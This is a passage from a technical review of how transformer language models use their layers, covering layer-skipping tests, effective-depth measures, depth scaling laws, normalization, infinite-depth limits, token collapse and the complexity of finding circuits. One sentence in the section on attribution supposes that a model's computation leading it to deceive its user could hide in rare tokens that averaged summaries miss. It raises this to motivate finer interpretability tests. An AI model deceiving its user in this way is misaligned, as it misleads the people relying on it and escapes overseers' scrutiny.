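Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use later layers for harder problems. They measured the importance of each layer, e_l, by how much skipping it changed later computations, and calculated a depth score:

depth score = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. If layer 30 mattered three times as much as layer 10, it would be 25. The score was calculated for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions require linking several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

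Csordás and colleagues also replaced a token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the model that token was still used. In an arithmetic problem, the tokens for early and late steps stayed important until about the same layer, around the middle of the model. If the model had solved the steps in order, it should have needed the later numbers until a deeper layer. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear. They acknowledge that they don't explain how models solve such problems without using more depth for the harder ones.

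Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth in three ways: the layer where contributions change from erasing to strengthening, the layer where the logit lens's distribution comes close to the final one, and the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the model's. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding.

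| Model | Total layers | Change from erasing to strengthening | Distribution close to final | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 40 | 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 60 | 61 |

By the first measure, all four models change over at roughly 60–70% of their depth, so a deeper model has more layers both before and after the change. The figure for the 32B model was also 43 on competition maths. Versions of the models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their depth either. They probably reason better because they write more tokens rather than because they compute more on each one.

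However, estimates of effective depth depend heavily on how it is defined. The 32B model has an effective depth of 43 by one measure and 61, nearly all of its layers, by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the second measure gave 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on competition maths. A constant average also doesn't rule out large differences between tokens.

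*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences, measured with the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia completed a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12. The model apparently needs fewer layers to continue an answer than to begin one.

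Prediction across layers has been described as "guess, then refine". In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third in the final layer, and later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. This shows that predictable tokens settle sooner, but not that difficult ones require a longer chain of reasoning. A noun may appear late because evidence for it accumulates gradually.

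A better test would vary only the number of reasoning steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, did this with short stories about families. For example, a model reads that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each answer is a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate steps. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relationships.

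In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, and most were poor at the task. Curth and colleagues also patched activations between pairs of stories that differed in one relationship. With longer chains, models generally began to move information between tokens in earlier layers, and so spent more layers combining it. Curth and colleagues describe these results as limited evidence that models adapt their depth, and suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and used a looser definition of difficulty.

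The effect was clearer after further training on the task. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, correct answers to harder stories emerged in later layers. But these models did worse on chains longer than those in their training and lost their general language ability. Changing only the attention weights preserved performance on longer chains and general language ability, but the answers then appeared at similar depths for all chain lengths. Ordinary language modelling may therefore limit how many layers a model can devote to reasoning.

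Csordás and colleagues found only a marginal change when they retrained all of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. But small models they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more depth for later steps. Transformers can evidently learn to use their depth this way, though it may be hard to teach this to a model that has already learned to use its depth differently.

### Comparing shallow and deep models

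A more direct way to look for new computation in a deep model is to predict its internal states from those of a shallower one. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B and measured each map's error. Layers at the same relative depth generally matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. If the extra layers did something new, many of them should instead have been hard to predict from the small model.

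This suggests that the larger model spreads the smaller one's computation over more layers. But the result comes from a single pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues note, and the best match between two layers can still leave out information that only the larger model has. A map between layers might also miss a rare computation with little effect on its average error.

Stretching does not explain why deeper models perform better. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that extra layers improve predictions mainly by averaging out errors. They fitted about 200 measurements from models of different sizes with the formula

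loss = A / width^0.98 + B / depth^1.2 + C / data^0.30 + D

Loss is the model's prediction error, and A, B, C and D are constants. The part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/depth, though the exponent for depth is uncertain by about 0.3 either way. Doubling the number of layers would therefore about halve that part.

If layers reduce error by averaging, the loss above its minimum should be proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Suppose each layer estimates the whole change that the model needs to make and adds 1/L of its estimate. The error each layer adds is then also proportional to 1/L. If these errors point in unrelated directions, the combined error is proportional to √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near the best possible prediction, the loss above its minimum grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/L.

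Layers could instead take small steps along a smooth path, with each step depending on where the last one ended. The error of each step would then be proportional to 1/L² and the combined error to 1/L^1.5, so the loss would fall as 1/L³. Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions by training small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent approached 3 after enough training when the 128 layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, but stayed near 1 when the layers had independent random weights. Smooth steps also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, so an exponent near 1 does not by itself prove that language models average.

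Measurements inside Pythia models further support the idea that layers make independent estimates. The first and last layers changed the residual stream's direction a lot at every depth. Changes made by the layers in between shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, which would be unlikely if the stream followed a smooth path. In the 410-million-parameter model, 99.6% of tokens received fairly even updates throughout the middle layers. Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other fits less well, since it suggests that layers correct one another rather than make independent estimates.

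Liu and colleagues reject only the strict form of composition, in which every added layer handles a new level of abstraction. Layers may still form groups with different functions, and averaging may occur within each group. In a patching experiment on Pythia 12B with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found one group of layers that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group that uses it to predict "Seattle". Adding layers might enlarge both groups without creating a third.

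Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found something similar in a setting where the best algorithm is known. They trained transformers on artificial languages in which each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols. The algorithm predicts the next token by working up the tree from the tokens seen so far, then back down to the next position. For a tree with four levels, this takes seven sequential steps. The activations of their eight-layer transformers closely tracked these steps.

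Doshi and colleagues trained deeper transformers on the same data and measured how similar translated sentences looked at each layer. The pattern across layers kept its shape but stretched to fill the available depth. They did not trace individual circuits. Transformers with too few layers made worse predictions. The seven steps are real composition, so a model can both compose and stretch. It needs enough layers for the steps its task requires, and it spreads those steps over any extra layers. Natural text may contain problems that need many more steps, in which case a deeper model could still learn something new.

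### Weak late layers and how to strengthen them

The weakness of late layers may come partly from normalization. In most current models, each sublayer normalizes its input but adds its output to the stream without normalizing the result, an arrangement called Pre-LN. The stream therefore tends to grow. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream has length 2 after four layers and 10 after 100. The next layer's vector is half as long as the stream in the first case and a tenth as long in the second. Training could compensate with larger weights in late layers, but it usually penalizes large weights.

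Sun and colleagues named this problem the curse of depth in 2025. Their remedy, described in *IMU-1* (2026), is to multiply the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l, which slows the residual stream's growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the diagnosis by comparing models of the same width but different depths. In the deeper models, the variance of the residual stream was higher, and individual layers were less useful and easier to swap.

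An alternative, Post-LN, normalizes the stream after each addition. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared the two designs in models with 130 million parameters. With Pre-LN, deep layers became very similar to one another, and removing most of the layers after the first did little harm. With Post-LN, layers became more distinct with depth, but the training signal reaching the early layers was very weak. *Mix-LN* concludes that Pre-LN is the root cause of ineffective deep layers.

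Other experiments suggest that normalization is only part of the explanation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the 1/√l remedy and found no improvement in any of its three measures of depth use. Growing a model during training did help. This method starts with a shallow model and repeatedly copies layers from the middle, and the copies can then change independently.

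In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared a grown model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. The grown model took about 80% as much compute to train. Both had a loss of 1.96 on held-out text, but the grown model scored 48% on simple reasoning tasks, such as finding c after "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b", while the ordinary model scored 35%. The grown model also relied more on its late layers, and its answers to such problems kept improving after the ordinary model's had levelled off. Both models used Pre-LN, so Pre-LN doesn't by itself make late layers idle. Kapl and colleagues found a similar shift towards late layers in models that repeat a block of layers.

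New designs also let much deeper models benefit from their layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a new method achieved the lowest loss at every depth tested, though each method was trained only once at 512 layers. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a modified Post-LN model with more than 1,000 layers, and the design outperformed Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024. Lower loss doesn't show that these models compose more, since averaging over more layers would also lower it. But interpretability researchers can't assume that the late layers of future models will be as weak as Llama's.

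### Evidence of longer computations

Some computations clearly require several layers in sequence, whatever most layers do on average. Csordás and colleagues found examples in Llama. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, which revealed strong direct connections between a few pairs of layers, often far apart. Some of these connections carried information between tokens, as induction heads do. The researchers argue that such circuits usually combine simple operations into a fixed larger one. They knew of no evidence that models flexibly reuse a complex mechanism, with its output serving sometimes as the answer and sometimes as a step towards another answer.

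Larger models also reason in several steps without writing them down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in getting from Dallas to Austin and Sonnet 4.5 did in computing 3² − 2. These examples need only a few dependent steps, which could easily fit into the first half of a model with 80 layers, so they are compatible with the weak late layers that Csordás and colleagues measured.

Newer models may need more of their depth. The improvement Lindsey reports in Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning could come from longer chains of computation, more parallel work at each layer, or more direct recall of facts. The studies of effective depth used open models released by 2025, so they can't show which explains the improvement.

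### Easy to summarize, hard to attribute

If deeper models used their added layers to compose more steps, researchers would have to explain each added layer separately, and each explanation would rely on those of the layers below. Small gaps would then compound, as they do in attribution graphs. If an explanation accounted for 95% of the influence at each step, only about 5% would still be traceable to the prompt after 60 dependent steps. If the same layers formed four stages, each explained equally well, about 81% would be traceable.

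Stretching therefore makes a model easier to summarize. A single description can cover forty layers that gradually raise the probability of "Seattle", and it wouldn't need to be longer for eighty. A good description of a 30-layer model might also help explain a 60-layer model trained on the same data, because researchers would know roughly where to look for each stage.

However, attributing an answer to particular layers becomes harder. Suppose each of 40 layers adds 0.1 to the lead of "Seattle" over its nearest rival, for a total of 4. Removing any one layer leaves a lead of 3.9, so no single layer seems important, even though removing all 40 would eliminate the lead. A program such as ACDC, which deletes connections that barely affect the output, could delete all these contributions one at a time. Attribution graphs can have the opposite problem of showing every small contribution, as in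 the chain of seven Copenhagen features.

Researchers can get around this by explaining and intervening on groups of layers rather than single layers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on editing facts in language models, in which changing a group of layers worked better than changing one. But the groups have to match how computation is divided among the layers. A 60-layer model has 1,770 possible groups of two or more consecutive layers, and results from Gupta, Yeung and colleagues suggest that the right boundaries may differ from token to token.

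Summaries like these can also miss unusual behaviour. If a model used a long chain of dependent layers on one token in 10,000, that token would hardly affect an average, but the computation that leads the model to deceive its user might happen there. To find these cases, researchers could run layer-skipping tests on far more than ten problems and examine the individual tokens where skipping a late layer has the largest effect.

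## What happens as the number of layers goes to infinity

If extra layers mostly divide the same work into smaller steps, a very deep network might approach a limit that is easier to describe than its separate layers. Engineers similarly treat water as a continuous fluid instead of tracking its molecules. Mathematicians have found several such limits for networks with a residual stream, and which one applies depends on how much each layer adds to the stream.

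### How much each layer adds

Most of this work starts from one equation:

h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−a) f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that enters layer l, f_l(h_l) is what the layer computes from it, and L is the number of layers. The exponent a sets how fast each layer's contribution shrinks as L grows. With a = 0, every layer adds its full output, as in a standard transformer. In a 100-layer network, each layer adds a tenth of its output if a = 1/2 and a hundredth if a = 1.

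Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, worked out what happens before training, when the weights are random. Suppose each layer's output is about as long as its input. Because the weights in each layer are random and independent, the output is on average perpendicular to the stream, so the squared lengths add:

average ‖h_(l+1)‖² = (1 + L^(−2a)) × average ‖h_l‖²

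Over L layers, the squared length therefore grows by a factor of (1 + L^(−2a))^L.

| Scaling | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Effect of the untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | The vector explodes |
| a = 1/2 | 2.59 | 2.70 | 2.72 | The vector changes randomly, by a similar amount at any depth |
| a = 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.001 | The vector hardly changes |

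Standard transformers avoid the explosion in the first row because they normalize the input to each sublayer, so the stream grows much more slowly.

With a = 1/2, the vector follows a random walk. A hundred steps of length 1/10 in unrelated directions cover a distance of about 1, and so do 10,000 steps of length 1/100. As L grows, the walk approaches Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a pollen grain in water. A stochastic differential equation describes this kind of movement, with random pushes acting continuously.

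With a = 1, the steps are so short that they get somewhere only if they agree. A hundred steps of length 1/100 cover a distance of 1 in a straight line but only about 0.1 in random directions. Marion and colleagues showed that if the weights change smoothly from layer to layer, the network approaches an ordinary differential equation:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

The variable t is the fraction of the network the vector has passed through, so layer 30 of 100 and layer 300 of 1,000 both correspond to t = 0.3. The equation gives the vector's velocity at every point, and the layers are steps along a smooth curve. This would help interpretability, because a description of the velocity around t = 0.3 would cover many neighbouring layers and would still apply if the network became deeper.

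### What training does to the limit

Random weights do not vary smoothly from layer to layer, so a standard network with a = 1 barely changes its input at the start of training. Training increases the effect because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same signal. Their updates therefore point in similar directions, and L contributions of size 1/L add up to about 1.

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that residual networks trained from standard random weights approach a smooth equation in this way. After a fixed number of training steps, the difference between the network's output and the limit is at most of the order of

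1/L + 1/√(LM)

where M is the number of units in each layer, such as neurons or attention heads. The first term comes from approximating a smooth curve by L separate steps. The second comes from the randomness of the starting weights, which averages out over all LM units in the network. Depth can therefore make up for width, and even a network with one unit per layer reaches the limit if it is deep enough. In Chizat's experiments, the error after 100 training steps closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). With one unit per layer, that gives 0.024 for 100 layers and 0.007 for 1,000.

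The theorem's constants depend on the number of training steps, so the bound could become loose over a full training run. Standard transformers also lack the 1/L multiplier that the theorem assumes. Earlier work on trained networks reached mixed conclusions. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) proved that a smooth limit can survive training, but Chizat notes that the proof needed specially coordinated starting weights. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues examined the weights of trained networks. They found a different ordinary differential equation from the usual one, a stochastic differential equation, or neither, depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function.

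The evidence so far is against a smooth curve in language models. In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues studied, the changes made by successive layers point in largely unrelated directions.

### Whether each layer still learns something of its own

These limits matter to engineers because the best learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, may be quite different for a 10-layer model and a 100-layer one. Finding it by trial and error is expensive for a large model. A parameterization is a set of rules for adjusting such settings with size, so that values tuned on a small model also work on a large one. Depth-μP, from *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), uses a = 1/2, while CompleteP, from *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a = 1. The two groups disagree about which choice makes better use of each layer.

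Yang and colleagues compare the residual stream at two points separated by a small fraction ε of the network's depth. With a = 1/2, the difference between the two points is roughly proportional to √ε, while for larger values of a, up to 1, it is proportional to ε. For points 1% of the depth apart, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. They conclude that with a = 1, nearby layers have almost the same output and the network wastes parameters.

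However, their case for a = 1/2 covers only layers with a single weight matrix. Transformer sublayers have several, and for these Yang and colleagues found that no choice of a worked well. The reason is easiest to see in a layer that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂. After training changes both matrices, their product is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The last term reflects what the two matrices have learned in combination. With a = 1/2, training stays stable only if the changes are about 1/√L as large as the starting weights. In a 100-layer network, each of the two middle terms then has size 0.1 and the last has size 0.01. Each layer adds a tenth of its output, so over 100 layers each middle term contributes about 1 and the last term about 0.1. In a 10,000-layer network, the last term would contribute about 0.01.

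With a = 1, the changes can be as large as the starting weights, and all the terms stay in proportion at any depth. Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy if, as the network grows, the effect of changing its weights approaches its linear approximation. They show that only a = 1 prevents this in every layer.

Their experiments also support a = 1 for transformers. Across models with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed the same only with CompleteP. In 179-layer models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, CompleteP saved 34% of the computation compared with μP, which adjusts only for width, while a = 1/2 did worse than μP. But even with CompleteP, extreme depth was not the best use of parameters at this size, since a 32-layer model had a loss of 2.286, compared with 2.330 for the 179-layer model.

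The two groups' claims are compatible, because a layer can avoid being lazy and still add much the same thing as its neighbours. Researchers could then explain neighbouring layers together, though they would still have to explain how the weights within each layer interact. With a = 1/2, neighbouring layers would differ more, but the effect of training on each layer would be close to a sum of separate effects, one for each weight matrix.

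### When all tokens become alike

The equations above follow one vector, but a transformer has one for every token, and attention mixes them by averaging. Repeated averaging tends to make things more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied how far this goes in a network that has only attention, with no MLPs and no skip connections to carry the stream past each layer. They measured the spread of the token vectors, meaning how far they are from all being identical. In simplified form, each layer obeys

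spread after ≤ c × (spread before)³

where c depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. If c is 1 and the spread starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The decline is doubly exponential, because the exponent in the bound, 3^L, itself grows exponentially with depth. Mathematically, the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one, with every row the same. In the puzzle about Bob, the positions for "Alice" and "Switzerland" would hold the same vector, and no later head could tell them apart.

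The cube appears because the attention weights depend on the same vectors that attention averages. As the vectors become more alike, each position attends more evenly to all the others, which mixes the vectors faster. The theorem guarantees a collapse only if the spread and the weights start small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse much more widely in experiments.

Skip connections protected most against the collapse in these experiments by letting each token's original vector bypass every layer. MLPs slowed the collapse, and normalization made no difference. The mathematical guarantee for skip connections is weak, because Dong and colleagues proved only that some choices of weights keep the tokens distinct, such as weights that make attention add nothing.

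The theorem also gives a reason why the longest paths through a transformer might matter little, even though there are very many of them. A long chain of attention heads passes on almost nothing except what all the tokens have in common. Dong and colleagues therefore describe attention networks with skip connections as ensembles of shallow networks, much as Veit and colleagues described residual networks for images. The argument is weaker for complete transformers, because MLPs between the heads could restore differences between tokens that attention had removed.

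Tokens can also collapse in a network that has skip connections. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles moving on the surface of a sphere, with depth as time. Normalization keeps them on the sphere, and attention pulls each token towards the others, most strongly towards those it resembles. The tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge very slowly until all the tokens are at a single point.

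If all the token vectors converged to a single point, the model's predictions would have no variety. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that real models avoid this because the vectors stay in separate clusters for so long. They found signs of clustering in ALBERT, a language model that applies the same layer repeatedly. On a paragraph from Wikipedia, the token vectors became more and more similar through its 24 layers, and more similar still when the researchers ran it for 48.

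The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) leaves out normalization, and in its model, tokens gather at the corners of a many-sided shape or along flat surfaces. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) use random value matrices that differ from layer to layer, with a = 1/2. They proved that two tokens can end up at opposite points of the sphere instead of merging, and simulations with more tokens also produced opposite groups. But opposite points lie on a single line, so most of the original variety is still lost.

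| Study | Skip connections | MLPs | Weights | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | No | No | Different in each layer, limited in size | All become identical |
| *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* | Yes | No | Same in every layer | They gather at corners or along flat surfaces |
| Geshkovski and colleagues | Yes | No | Same in every layer | They form a few clusters, which slowly merge into one |
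| Fedorov and colleagues | Yes | No | Random value matrices | Two tokens merge or end up opposite each other |

Trained language models violate most of these assumptions. They have MLPs, many heads per layer and, usually, different weights in each layer. A trained value matrix can push tokens apart as well as pull them together. Tokens can't attend to later positions, whereas all the particles in Geshkovski and colleagues' model attract one another. Training also works against collapse, since a model with identical vectors at every position would have to make the same prediction at each one. Collapse is therefore better understood as a tendency of attention that the rest of the network counteracts than as a prediction about deeper language models.

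### Networks with a thousand layers

Researchers have trained transformers far deeper than today's commercial models. In *DeepNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) reached 1,000 layers by using a new normalization function, with starting weights chosen to match, to limit how much each update can change the model. Their 200-layer translation model with 3.2 billion parameters beat a 48-layer model with 12 billion by 5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely translations match human ones.

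More recently, Chen and Wei built language models with more than 1,000 layers by replacing the usual skip connection with one modelled on highway networks, an older design that weights the incoming vector against the layer's output. Outside language, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) applies very deep networks to agents that learn to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations.

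Common designs still have trouble at great depth. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, training with ordinary Post-LN broke down at 192 layers. Scaling the input of layer l by 1/√l, which is meant as a remedy, made models worse beyond 96 layers. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth did not change this pattern.

It is unclear whether anyone has traced a computation through a 1,000-layer transformer. Csordás and colleagues ran layer-skipping tests on models as deep as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. Going from 100 layers to 1,000 of the same size would multiply the computation needed to test all connections between heads by about 1,000, and a cross-layer transcoder would need about 500,000 decoder matrices. Simpler experiments would take less computation. For example, if a network is close to the smooth limit, swapping layers 500 and 510 should make hardly any difference.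 The swap might also do little harm if the layers make independent corrections, but then their contributions should point in unrelated directions.

### From signals to algorithms

In a smooth limit, a vector changes gradually as it moves through the network, but the limit doesn't determine what those changes compute. The function f(h, t) could look up a fact, add two numbers or do something no researcher has thought of. So two networks with the same scaling can approach the same kind of equation even if their algorithms are completely different.

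The limits do help with the question of how errors in explanations build up. If every layer amplifies incoming errors by the same percentage, they grow without limit as the network gets deeper. If each layer's contribution is proportional to 1/L, however, its amplification factor is more like 1 + K/L, where K measures how sensitive the layers are to their input. Over the whole network this comes to

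(1 + K/L)^L, which is never more than e^K

With K = 3, errors grow 14-fold over 10 layers, 19-fold over 100 and 20-fold over 1,000. If an explanation misses a fixed share of each layer's contribution, the error each layer adds also shrinks in proportion to 1/L, so the total stays bounded. Adding layers would then make explanations only a little less accurate. The calculation holds only if K stays the same as layers are added, which may not be true of trained weights.

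In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) derived equations for how features change during training under Depth-μP. The main difficulty was that the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, so features and gradients depend on each other in a complicated way. They proved that, in a network with L layers, the effect of this dependence is proportional to 1/L² in each layer, compared with 1/L for the main effect of learning, so its total over all layers shrinks as the network gets deeper. To test this, they trained image classifiers whose backward pass started from unrelated random weights, and found that even moderately deep networks learned almost exactly as usual. The proof covers only layers with a single weight matrix, so it excludes transformers.

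In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) found a serious limitation of the a = 1 limit. They calculated that when the inputs have very many dimensions, an infinitely wide and deep network learns only a linear function, a weighted sum of the input numbers, in its first three training steps. It can't yet learn even a product of two input numbers, the simplest case in which the effect of one depends on the other. Experiments supported the calculation. The quantity f(2x) + f(0) − 2f(x) is always zero for a linear function, and in trained networks it shrank as the number of input dimensions grew.

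Narovlansky and Hanin conclude that such limits may be too rigid to explain how networks learn features. However, their inputs were unstructured random numbers, while text has a lot of structure that a network might use. They expect the same pattern to hold later in training but have not proved it.

Another approach is to start from a known algorithm and ask what depth adds to it. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, did this for the second half of an induction head's job, which is to find a matching token and copy the value attached to it. With ordinary attention, one layer was enough. They then made the task harder by asking for the average value of the two most similar tokens. Attention weights vary smoothly with similarity, so a head can't reliably give exactly half its attention to each of the two closest tokens and none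 to a third that is almost as close. In this version, extra layers kept helping:

loss = shared error + (layer-specific error) / L

If the shared error were 0.1 and the layer-specific error 0.4, the loss would be 0.5 with one layer, 0.14 with ten and 0.104 with 100. Each layer performs the same retrieval, and averaging reduces the errors they don't share. A researcher could explain a 100-layer version of this model by describing the retrieval once and measuring how the layers' errors vary.

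This is a possible mechanism for the 1/L improvement that Liu and colleagues measured in language models, and the two studies share three authors. But the experimental design partly builds in the averaging. In the main experiments, every layer reads the same unchanging context, so the layers effectively work in parallel and can't use one another's results. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/L improvement after relaxing some of these simplifications. They also chose a task whose solution they already knew, whereas interpretability researchers are trying to find the algorithm a language model uses.

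## What complexity theory proves about explaining deeper networks

Finding the algorithm inside a trained network is a computational problem, and complexity theorists study how much computation such problems take. They start with an exact question about a network, such as whether some circuit of at most 50 neurons gives the same output as the whole network, and ask how the time needed to answer it grows with the network's size. They consider a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

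The results concern the worst case, so a question is hard if no efficient method answers it correctly for every network, even if it is easy to answer for many. Hardness proofs also rely on unproved assumptions, usually that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Theorists call the hardest problems of this kind NP-complete, and an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all.

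### Four questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose one road connects towns A and B, another connects B and C, and a small network checks whether every road has a police station at one end or the other. Its inputs a, b and c are 1 for a town with a station and 0 for a town without:

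h₁ = relu(1 − a − b)

h₂ = relu(1 − b − c)

answer = yes if h₁ + h₂ = 0, otherwise no

The relu function turns negative numbers into zero, so each hidden neuron is active only if its road has no station. With no stations anywhere, the network outputs no. The table gives the four questions that Barceló and colleagues asked, their answers in this example, and how hard each question is to answer for three kinds of model. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers.

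| Question | Answer in the example | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip the answer? | One (build a station in B) | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | Two (no station in A or B) | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the answer? | "No station in A" does not | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
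| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | 1 in 4 if B has no station | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If P ≠ NP, no efficient method exists for any entry in the last column. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The claim that the second question is harder for multilayer perceptrons than for decision trees depends on this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

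The first question is easy for a perceptron because each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. A program can rank the inputs by how much they support the answer and flip the ones that support it most. Hidden layers make the effect of one input depend on others. In the example, a station in A matters only if B has none.

If a network represents a map of a thousand towns, with one hidden neuron for each road, the first question becomes how few towns need a station so that every road has a station on at least one end. This is Vertex Cover, a classic NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues also used in their proof. A network needs only one hidden layer to express it.

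### Depth on a finer scale

All of these hardness results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so they don't show whether deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. To find out, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, the study of whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some number k in it is small.

Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing k towns so that every road on a map has a chosen town at one end, can be solved in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map. For k = 10 and a size of one million, that is about a billion steps. Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable, and they form the class FPT. Clique, the problem of finding k people who all know one another, seems different. Among a million people there are about 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten, and nobody has found a method whose dependence on k is separate from its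 dependence on the number of people. Clique belongs to a class called W[1], which most theorists believe is larger than FPT.

Above W[1] there is a hierarchy of classes based on logical circuits of increasing depth. Barceló and colleagues used a version called W(Maj), whose circuits consist of gates that take a majority vote. They took k to be the number of inputs that may change, and proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the first question in the table is

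- at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[t]
- no harder than the problems in W(Maj)[3t + 7]

This puts the problem of explaining 6-layer networks at level 10 or below (t = 1) and the problem of explaining 36-layer networks at level 11 or above (t = 11). If level 11 contains harder problems than level 10, explaining a 36-layer network is harder in this sense than explaining a 6-layer one.

The theorem assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ and that each weight has a limited number of digits. It separates only networks of very different depths. For a 30-layer network, the general formula guarantees a difference only when the deeper network has at least 108 layers. A "layer" here is one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU, with no attention or residual stream.

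The result may not carry over to transformers. A hardness proof applies to any family of networks that can simulate the ones in the proof, but comparing depths also requires an upper limit on how hard shallow networks are to explain. Barceló and colleagues proved such a limit only for their restricted multilayer perceptrons.

### The cost of finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied questions about a network's neurons, whereas the questions above are about its inputs. They define a circuit in a multilayer perceptron as a subset of the neurons, and call it sufficient for an input if the circuit alone gives the same output as the whole network on that input. Their basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons, or to report that none exists.

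Suppose neurons A, B and C send 2, 1 and 1 to an output neuron that needs a total of at least 2. A alone is enough. But a program that tries deleting A first will find that B and C still supply the required 2, so it will delete A and then have to keep both B and C. It can't remove anything more from this circuit, although a smaller one exists. Automated methods such as ACDC, which delete connections one at a time, can get stuck in the same way.

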